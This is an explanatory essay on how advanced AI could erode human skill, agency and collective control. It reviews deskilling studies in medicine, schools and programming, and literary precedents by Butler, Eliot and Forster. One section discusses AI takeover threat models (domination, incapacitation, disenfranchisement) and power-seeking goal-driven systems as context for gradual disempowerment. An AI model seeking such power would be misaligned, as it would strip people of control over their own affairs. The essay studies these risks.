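# How advanced AI could erode human capability and agency over time

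## What would it mean for AI to erode human capability and agency?

AI would erode human capability and agency if people came to rely on it for so much of their work, judgment and government that they could no longer do without it. This could happen in several ways, none of which requires AI to rebel. Researchers in medicine, philosophy and AI safety have each described parts of the process, often under different names, and they disagree about how likely it is and how much of it would matter.

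AI could erode people's skills, their agency and their collective control, and any one of these losses can happen without the other two. For example, a hospital might install good software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays and other scans before a radiologist opens them. After some years, she may have become worse at finding tumours on her own. Or she may find them as well as ever but no longer ask herself whether she agrees with the marks. Or neither may have happened to her, but her country's hospitals now depend on the software so heavily that no ministry, court or medical association could change how it screens patients, let alone switch it off.

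### Skill, agency and collective control

Skill loss, or deskilling, means that a person becomes worse at doing a task unaided after relying on a tool that does it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a doctor's job shifts from making a diagnosis to validating one that software has proposed, and she loses the daily practice that maintained her skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but that together they erode the skill.

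If the software does the reading during the years when her trainee was supposed to learn it, he never acquires the skill. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) calls this "never-skilling". The radiologist can measure herself against her earlier record and get the skill back by practising again, but the trainee has no earlier record and no skill to recover.

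It is less clear how easily anyone would notice deskilling. *AI as Teammate* treats it as the most visible failure of its kind, because doctors score lower on tests they used to pass, whereas Natali and colleagues call it gradual and often imperceptible. Both can be right, because a hospital will see the decline only if it tests its doctors with the software off.

Both kinds of loss start with cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task, such as remembering or reasoning, to something outside one's head. Writing a shopping list is a harmless example. Abdulnour and colleagues think offloading rote work benefits medical students because it leaves them more attention for harder work. They worry when students offload the clinical reasoning itself.

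Agency is the ability to form one's own aims and judgments and act on them with effect. A person can lose a skill and keep all of it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The skill is gone, and the person can still go where she wants. On their account, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on that judgment. A radiologist who has lost her eye for small tumours, knows it, and still works out with each patient what to do about the software's findings is more or less in the navigator's position. (Only more or less, because it may take the lost eye to notice when the software is wrong.)

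A person's agency can also erode while her capabilities stay intact. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person who values a forest, is short of time, and asks an AI to draft her public comment on a plan to clear it. The comment goes out under her name but misstates her view, though she could have written an accurate one herself. A single such comment erodes little, and Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that they measure outcomes, not capacities. Her agency erodes when she makes a habit of not checking what the AI produces for her.

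*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts 8,356 hypothetical risk scenarios about AI agents in the workplace. In 1,420 of them (17.0%), workers stop questioning, checking or independently judging what the agent produces, and this group is larger than the one about lost manual skill. Because the scenarios are hypothetical, the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens, but it does suggest that "deskilling" often refers to workers no longer exercising their own judgment rather than losing manual skill.

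Deference is not a loss in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let another person decide. The radiologist who always accepts the software's marks might still be able to start disagreeing tomorrow. But an ability she has not exercised for ten years is hard to tell from one she no longer has, and her patients get the software's judgment in either case. Losses of capability and agency also seem likely to worsen each other, though it is unsettled which leads to which. Natali and colleagues found that some medical papers treat over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling and others treat it as the consequence.

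Collective control is the ability of people together to steer, correct or reverse what their economies, states and cultures do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and lists what this requires. For a national screening programme, the requirements are roughly that the health service can change its aims, for instance to raise the age at which screening starts, find out how the programme is doing, decide what to do next and intervene. It also needs enough capacity to cope when something goes wrong, including doctors who can read scans during an outage. The aims of its hospitals and suppliers must also stay roughly in line with its own.

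A failure at any of these points reduces the health service's control, without necessarily giving that control to the software. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone can cause people to lose control. They add that control always belongs to someone in particular, at a particular level. This is why a country can have many skilled, independent-minded radiologists and still be unable to change course. A country could also keep control while skill across the profession falls, if it decided that most doctors no longer need to read routine scans but kept a few training centres open so that it could reverse the decision.

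These losses can occur separately, so evidence of one is not evidence of another. If endoscopists detect fewer growths without AI after a period of working with it, that is evidence about their skill, but it doesn't show whether they have stopped thinking for themselves or whether their hospitals could return to the old way of working.

In AI safety research, alignment means that an AI system does what its developers or users intend. Many definitions also mention the system's goals and values, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that scientists still largely don't understand what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice researchers work on making AI behave as intended. By that standard, the radiologist's software is aligned because it finds tumours, as everyone wanted, but each of the three losses could still follow.

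Enfeeblement is the extreme end of this process, where humanity has delegated so much to AI that it can no longer run its own affairs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, classifies it as a systemic risk, one that comes from how AI fits into society and does not require any single system to behave badly. Enfeeblement combines skill loss in most important areas with an eventual loss of collective control.

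### Slow loss and sudden takeover

Much of the writing about AI catastrophe concerns takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three conditions in which a takeover might leave people, and Chin and colleagues summarise them in their paper on loss of control:

- **Domination**: AI systems exercise power over humans. For Bales this power must also be illegitimate. A good basketball coach has power over the team, but the players consent to it and benefit from it, so the coach does not dominate them.
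- **Incapacitation**: AI systems undermine people's power to obtain what a good life requires, such as food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do.
- **Disenfranchisement**: AI systems, and no longer humans, play the key role in deciding where civilisation goes.

A slow erosion is mostly a matter of disenfranchisement, which is the loss of collective control carried to its limit. Incapacitation enters in part. It is not the same as skill loss, since a radiologist who cannot read a scan unaided can still feed herself and see her friends, but a population that had forgotten how to do most things would be incapacitated on the day its machines failed. Domination hardly enters, because it takes someone or something that wields the power, unless one counts the mere ability to control people as domination even when nobody uses it. (Bales discusses that view and then concentrates on power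 that AI systems actually exercise.)

Disenfranchisement can also occur on its own. Bales imagines humans who keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. These people may have everything they need, but they have no say in most of what happens.

Bales developed his terms to discuss takeover, and only some of his argument applies to a gradual loss of capability and agency. He sets aside the possibility that AI might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand and shape it, though he grants that this is a form of disempowerment. He also sets aside a possibility he raises in his notes, that many AI systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. His main argument relies on goal-driven systems that seek power. A slow loss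 needs some other cause. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose that AI weakens human influence as it replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state.

Gradual erosion of human agency is easy to overlook because it may not fit neatly into existing risk categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, as a malfunction. It classes "risks to human autonomy", which concern people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, as systemic risks. Neither description fits very well if every AI system in a country obeys its operator and every citizen can think for herself, but nobody can change the country's general direction.

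Unlike a successful takeover, a slow loss of human influence has no single moment when disaster strikes, and for most of its course it would feel like convenience. We therefore need a way to tell a catastrophe from an ordinary downside of progress. To be a catastrophe, the loss would have to be irreversible, take away most of people's influence, and reach across the economy, government and culture, rather than affecting one profession as in the radiologist's case.

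Irreversibility is the hardest condition to meet. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider humanity permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. They accept that people might be alive and prosperous the whole time. Delegation alone does not meet this standard, because people may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Grey and Segerie similarly call a harm "catastrophic" if it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and "existential" if humanity could never recover its full potential. By their definition, a slow loss that was large, general and irreversible would be existential.

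*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the objection that people would correct a slow loss as it emerged, and for the radiologist this objection is strong. According to *AI as Teammate*, deskilling has a straightforward cure, at least in principle, which is to give people back the practice that the tool displaced. But the cure works only while someone can still teach the skill, doctors care enough to ask for the practice, and the hospital is free to turn the software off for a morning. These conditions require skill, agency, and a small degree of collective control, respectively. The three losses are otherwise separate, but people would rely partly on each of these capacities to recover the other two. If AI eroded only one of them, the objection would probably hold. Whether AI would erode all three together is an empirical question.

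### Butler, Eliot and Forster

Writers imagined this long before computers existed. In June 1863, Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he argued that humans were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. Butler had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in the colony, according to the historical chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*.

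Butler describes a loss of collective control in which people keep most of their skills. His machines still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, and he expects people to be better off under the machines' rule, much as a horse or a dog is better off with a kind owner. He ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if anyone replies that this is impossible, servitude has already begun. It is hard to know how seriously he meant this, but it gives a test for whether people have lost control permanently, which is whether they can still undo what they have made.

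George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879) describes a loss of skill that leads to enfeeblement and then extinction. Its narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones, and he imagines one that draws correct conclusions and, after some improvement, finds true premises as well. His optimistic friend Trost answers that machines are extensions of the human body, need people to build and run them, and free minds for better work. The narrator replies that machines may one day repair and reproduce themselves, and that by then most people will have degenerated for want of anything to do. Human ability shrinks along with the demand for it, and natural selection removes what is left, although the narrator also protests that nobody really holds such views.

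E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", published in November 1909, contains all three losses. The anniversary note *Nov. 1, 1909* describes the story's people as living alone in small rooms in vast underground cities, with all their physical comforts provided. Forster shows the loss of agency through a character's own reasoning. When Kuno tells his mother that he wants to visit the surface of the earth, she admits that there is no harm in it but sees no advantage either. She has no order to cite and hardly seems to need one; her considered objection is that the visit is "contrary to the spirit of the age". The other losses become apparent when the Machine begins to fail, because by then no one understands it as a whole or can mend it.

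Readers have disagreed about what the age of the idea shows. In the online discussion *AI Doomerism in 1879*, which reprints Eliot's chapter, one commenter argues that if a Victorian could state the core of the worry, people who now think an AI disaster is probable are unlikely to have reached that view through technical facts about modern systems. Another answers that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and that this does not make the Wright brothers' beliefs any less technical. The second commenter seems right, since people may later find good evidence for an old guess. But that evidence is still needed, because Butler reasoned from a steamship and Eliot from a machine that weighed coins, and neither had measured a decline in anyone's abilities.

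## Does using AI weaken people's skills?

Using AI can weaken people's skills, but the evidence is much stronger for people learning a skill than for people who already have it. In several randomised experiments, learners who let a chatbot do the work did worse without it afterwards. In others, learners with an ordinary chatbot ended up knowing more than learners without one. Researchers have studied experienced professionals less, and two studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies reached opposite conclusions.

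To test for skill loss, researchers have to measure what people can do without AI. Psychologists distinguish performance (how well someone does a task during practice) from learning (what remains after a delay and in changed conditions). In a review of the evidence, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) stresses that either can improve without the other. For example, a student may hand in an excellent essay that a chatbot wrote and learn nothing from it. AI companies' records of millions of conversations mostly show how people use AI, and provide very little evidence of their unaided abilities.

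### Why skill might fall

The most obvious cause is lost practice. A programmer who writes her own code does much of her learning by working out what error messages mean and fixing her mistakes. Fan connects this with what psychologists call desirable difficulties. Practice that feels harder, because people have to recall things and correct their own errors, often produces more durable learning than smoother practice. If people learn partly through this effort, they will learn less when an assistant removes it.

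People may also try less hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect that speed, and working unaided starts to feel like more trouble. Each task they hand over then makes it more tempting to hand over the next. The researchers also suggest that people who never work through a hard problem alone don't find out what they are capable of, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. They offer both ideas as possible explanations of their results and did not test either one separately.

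AI may also weaken people's skills by making them less attentive, especially where software monitors the same thing they do. A doctor who expects the software to mark anything suspicious may search the rest of the screen less carefully, and she may keep that habit when the software is off.

These causes would act at different speeds. A person who stops practising forgets over months or years, while effort and attention can drop within minutes and might return as quickly. Never-skilling can begin at once, because a learner misses practice as soon as she hands a task to AI. So when researchers find a decline after an hour, or even three months, forgetting is not the most likely explanation.

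### Experienced doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and removes those she finds. The usual measure of her performance is her adenoma detection rate, the proportion of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors at four Polish clinics found adenomas, which are precancerous growths, before and after the clinics introduced AI software in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics ran it only on some days, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795).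 In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The study's main weakness is that it is observational. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced the software, so anything else that changed that winter might have contributed. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower after the software was introduced. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded,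 and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

The decline also didn't extend to the most serious growths. The doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per unaided colonoscopy before the software arrived and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out that the doctors missed something serious, but they give no sign of it.

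Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to do something after decades of practice. It seems more plausible that they had come to expect the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. Budzyń and colleagues describe a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which is consistent with either explanation. A lapse of attention might disappear after a week of working without the software, but a doctor who had lost the ability to spot adenomas would need retraining.

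However, Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points while doctors were using it. Patients examined with the software are therefore probably better off, and the harm falls on patients examined without it.

Okumura and colleagues (2025) found no such decline in what doctors detected unaided. They followed endoscopists at one centre for three years after it introduced similar software and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. An editorial on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that doctors who had already found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients got better, including on examinations without the software, while those who had started below that level neither improved nor declined. The editorial also lists the study's limits: it covered a single centre and no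 beginners, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the software.

The three-year study is a much better test of skill loss than Budzyń and colleagues' three-month study. But theirs covered four clinics rather than one, and there is less reason to suspect their result of bias in favour of the product. Both results could be right, because doctors might slacken while the software is new and recover as they learn to work with it, though neither study was designed to detect this. For now, I consider it an open question whether AI makes experienced doctors worse.

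### School students and programmers

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers have been able to randomly assign people to use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some students practised without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with a version of that chatbot that gave teacher-prepared hints and withheld solutions. Fan reports that the ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

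Students who used the hint-giving chatbot more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than students who had worked alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were a great success. The hint-giving version seems to have prevented the harm without adding much learning. Fan is more cautious, and notes that failing to detect a deficit does not show there was none.

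In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a smaller trial with working programmers. The 52 participants knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half also had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

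According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people also need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, and the median participant with AI ran into one.

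More than half of these programmers had been coding for at least seven years, but all of them were new to Trio, so none of them lost a skill they had once had. Shen and Tamkin observed a small, hour-long instance of never-skilling. Their sample was small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show how much either group would have remembered a month later. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn Trio properly.

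Liu and colleagues ran three larger experiments on whether AI makes people give up sooner. In the first, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5-based assistant in a sidebar, which the researchers had given the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension. The table gives the results for the final three problems.

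| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed many weak participants from the control group but few from the AI group, who could get the answers from the assistant. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

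The evidence that AI weakens performance a few minutes later is therefore stronger than the evidence that it weakens persistence. Skipping problems is also an uncertain measure of general persistence, because participants were paid the same whether or not they solved them. Someone who has just lost a convenient tool might decide that three more fraction problems aren't worth doing and still work hard at something she cares about. The participants had also learned fractions years earlier, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten them in fifteen minutes. The AI group more likely did worse because it hadn't warmed up on a dozen problems as the control group had, or because it had stopped trying.

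The best-known study in this area is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays with or without a chatbot. Liu and colleagues list it among the studies with small samples. It also provides only indirect evidence about skill. Someone who lets a chatbot draft her essay is presumably thinking less hard at the time, but a recording of her brain activity can't establish how well she will write by herself next month.

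### Evidence that people learn from AI

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They allowed half to use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account. Then they tested everyone without AI, once immediately and once about a week later.

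On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. A week later, the students without AI scored 50.0%, and those who had used AI were still 3.9 points ahead without using it this time. That 3.9-point lead is 0.21 standard deviations, roughly the difference between a student in the middle of the class and one who does better than 58% of it. The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays in the second session, again without AI.

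These gains are less certain than they may appear. In the first session, students with access to AI were more likely to admit breaking the test's rules, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the immediate gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but its results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the results clearly don't show the loss that Shen and Tamkin found.

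The two experiments had contrasting results even though both gave people up to 35 minutes with GPT-4o and tested them straight afterwards. Different instructions and incentives may explain much of the contrast. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish quickly, whereas Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets, and gave them little else to do with any time they saved. Most of these students used the full 35 minutes. With AI, they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. Whether AI helps or hinders learning may therefore depend on whether people are trying to learn or just to finish. The experiments also differed in subject and participants, so this is only a plausible explanation.

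If this is right, students outside the laboratory will often do worse than those in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, because many of them use AI to save time. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this and do not claim that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall. They cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as classmates who didn't use it scored the same as those classmates. Fan describes a similar pattern in 3.2 million recorded interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones.

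Contractor and Reyes also pooled the results of 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI generally prevents people from learning. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because many of the experiments used tools with special restrictions or teaching features. Publication bias may also inflate such averages. Fan cites a pooled analysis in mathematics education that found substantial signs of this bias, and a review of 56 studies in which only 21% met a minimum standard for number of participants.

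The most important contrary evidence from the workplace is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more issues on average, and the less experienced agents tended to gain most, as in several other kinds of work. When the assistant was unavailable, the agents appeared to keep what they had learned, which suggests they had not simply been relying on it.

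This job may differ from Shen and Tamkin's programming tasks because a support agent who uses an AI's advice still conducts the conversation and finds out at once whether the advice worked. An agent may have dozens of these conversations in a week, each a worked example of how to handle a problem, whereas a programmer who pastes in a finished solution may never look at it again. The evidence is weaker in one respect, because it relies on times when the assistant was unavailable rather than on a test that the researchers set for everyone. Contractor and Reyes cautiously describe it as "consistent with learning". But it comes from people doing their actual jobs, unlike the evidence from an hour with an unfamiliar programming library or a page of fractions.

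Other workplace studies have mixed results. Shen and Tamkin cite two in which people did better work with AI but lost the advantage when they worked alone. In one, Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton" that let non-technical consultants do data science only while they used it. The consultants' existing skills didn't decline, but they didn't learn data science. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), in which senior lawyers' unaided writing improved after they worked with an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers' did not.

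### Answers, explanations and first attempts

In most of these studies, people who asked AI for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked it for answers. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their participants and sorted the participants who had AI into six patterns of use. In three, participants had the assistant write all the code, gradually moved towards that, or repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors. These groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. In the other three, participants asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or questioned the assistant about its code afterwards. These groups averaged between 65% and 86%, about as well as or better than the people without AI. The participants who delegated everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but those who asked only about concepts took just 22 minutes.

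Liu and colleagues found the same in their second experiment. Participants who said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, against 76% for those who had used it for hints and 77% for the control group. Contractor and Reyes's students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays than the control group in the first session (by 1.5 standard deviations), but this advantage was gone in the second session, which was without AI.

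In all three studies, however, people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been people who would have done well anyway. There is some evidence of this in Liu and colleagues' results. Some of the people who had the assistant never used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Neither group had any help from AI, so not using it can't by itself explain the difference. More probably, the people who ignored the assistant were more able or more determined. Their scores on three easy problems beforehand did not differ significantly from anyone else's, but that is a crude measure. The groups in Shen and Tamkin's trial were also very small, and the 86% average comes from two people.

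Two of the studies also differ in how many people chose the harmful kind of use. Of the people Liu and colleagues gave the assistant to, 61% used it mainly to get answers. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, only 9% of the students who used AI did so solely to have it do the work for them, and another 27% combined this with asking for explanations. This again suggests that people's reasons for doing a task affect how they use AI. Delegation appears to be common in ordinary student use. Fan cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations with its assistant Claude that classed about 47% as direct requests, in which the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. However, a direct request isn't always a way of avoiding work, and the analysis did not measure what the students learned.

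Expertise seems to help, but not reliably. The senior patent lawyers and the strongest endoscopists in Okumura and colleagues' study improved after working with AI, perhaps because they knew enough to judge its suggestions and see what they had missed. But the Polish doctors were also highly experienced, and their unaided detection fell. General experience also doesn't protect someone learning something new. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants without AI outscored those with it at every level of coding experience.

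Teachers often advise students to attempt a task before turning to AI. The best support Fan reviews for this advice is a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), in which 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures, which is a very large effect. They had to produce every attempt themselves, so they could not hand the practice over to the AI. The order itself may not matter, however. The two programmers with the highest average in Shen and Tamkin's trial had the assistant write the code first, then questioned it until they understood the code. This suggests that thinking about the work matters more than whether it happens before or after using AI, though two people are very weak evidence.

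### AI tutors that protect learning

An AI tutor can be designed so that the easiest way to use it is also a helpful one. Bastani and colleagues made their hint-giving chatbot by adding instructions and material from teachers to an existing AI model, so any school or company could do something similar. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, in which researchers randomly steered learners towards a particular way of using the same tool. Randomization largely prevents the results from being skewed by abler people choosing better ways of using AI.

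In four of the six experiments, steering raised learners' later scores. Students who used the hint-giving chatbot scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the exam than those who used the ordinary one. Written guidance on how to use AI raised scores by 0.22 in a study by Gallegos (2026), and a requirement to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14 in a study by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026). Hou and colleagues (2026) reported a gain of 0.78 from giving learners a structured sequence of prompts. In the other two experiments, steering made no clear difference. Bassner and colleagues (2026) found that students learned about as much from ChatGPT as from a tutor designed to support them step by step. In a study by Franco and colleagues (2026), written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results.

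Tutors of this kind often help, though usually modestly, and changing what students do with the chatbot isn't always enough. Tutors can also withhold too much help. In a semester-long trial of 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), which Fan reviews, some students received AI feedback that told them what to change, some received only questions meant to prompt reflection, and some received a mixture. The odds that a student revised her work were roughly three times higher with direct feedback than with questions alone, and the mixture worked better still. Revising work is not the same as learning from it, but a beginner who doesn't know what to do with a reflective question probably won't learn much from the question either.

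A more basic problem is that learners may not choose the tutor that protects their skills. Liu and colleagues expect measures such as AI that answers with questions to help only slightly, because people can always get the full answer elsewhere. A student whose school gives her a tutor that only offers hints can open an ordinary chatbot at home. Contractor and Reyes point out that before AI, even a student who cared only about her grade had to read and write to earn it, and she learned something by doing so. Now she can get the grade without reading or writing. They conclude that the incentives colleges set will matter, but they don't say how colleges should change them. One obvious step would be to give more weight to work students do without AI, such as exams and quizzes like those that revealed the losses in these experiments.

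People also misjudge how AI affects them, so it is risky to rely on them to notice a problem. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Students who had used AI came close, guessing 3.0. But even professionals who have used AI can be wrong about its effect. In a study by Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. This study measured speed rather than skill, but people who misjudge how fast they work with AI may also not notice a slow decline in how well they work without it.

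### Years, recovery and general ability

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, and few of the researchers tested participants more than a week later. One exception is a trial by Barcaui (2025), again described by Fan, in which 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. That is worrying, but the trial measured what students remembered from one period of study, not the effects of using AI every day for years. Daily users might get steadily worse, or they might suffer one small loss and then adjust.

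Longer studies have other weaknesses. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed staff and students at a German institute three times over six months, during which the share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. They had only 21 to 36 respondents each time and no control group, and they say six months is too short to judge long-term effects on skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an observational study of programmers, finds that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with relying on AI. The paper reports that its tests establish a real change in practice style but do not show that AI caused it. Okumura and colleagues' study of three years of colonoscopies remains the longest direct test of unaided skill among these studies, and it found no loss.

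None of these studies measured whether people recover once they practise again. The Polish clinics could have turned the software off for a month and checked whether the detection rate rose again, and Liu and colleagues could have given their participants 20 more fraction problems instead of three. If the participants had caught up by the tenth problem, they would only have needed to warm up after using AI, but if they were still behind, the result would be far more serious.

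The studies also don't measure general ability. Each tested one specific skill or area of knowledge, such as fractions, the Trio programming library or detecting adenomas. A student who learned less about Trio because an AI wrote her code may be no worse at programming or at thinking in general. The damage would be most likely to spread to other tasks through reduced persistence, since people need persistence to learn almost anything, but Liu and colleagues' evidence on persistence was their least robust. They caution against reading their results as proof that AI lowers persistence and independent ability across all tasks.

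In most of these experiments, people had to ask a chatbot questions, and composing a question sometimes made them think. AI agents now carry out whole programming tasks with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with agents, so they describe their own result as a lower bound.

Fan concludes that nobody has shown AI to be eroding skills across a population, and that nobody could have, because the large datasets don't measure skill and the studies that do are small. She proposes recruiting people who agree to share their records of AI use, testing them regularly without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts.

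## Can a whole society lose know-how it once had?

A society can lose know-how it once had, and some small, isolated societies probably did. It is much less certain that AI could cause such a loss in a large society with schools, libraries and professions. Nobody has documented a case of this, and the most developed argument that it could happen is a mathematical model that depends on a quantity no one has measured.

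### Why individual losses may not add up

A society doesn't need most of its members to have a skill. Few people today can shoe a horse, but enough farriers remain that horse owners rarely have to worry about finding one. If AI made most programmers worse at finding errors in code, a few thousand who stayed good at it might be enough to handle the cases where AI fails and to teach others.

Records help too. A programmer who forgets how a library works can look it up, and a hospital that keeps old scans and the eventual diagnoses can use them to train radiologists long after the last expert has left. The trainees would learn slowly without a teacher, but they could check their answers against the diagnoses.

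These safeguards can fail when a skill has so few practitioners that a handful of retirements or deaths ends the practice, or when it has plenty of practitioners but no learners. They can also fail when part of the skill is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words, because books then preserve only the part that was easy to explain.

A lack of learners is easy to miss because its effects come late. Suppose a profession's members are spread evenly over 40-year careers, and it stops training new people today. In ten years it will still have three-quarters of its members, all of them experienced, and they would score as well as ever on tests of skill. When the last of them retires in year 40, the profession will have lost the skill entirely, even though no individual ever got worse at it.

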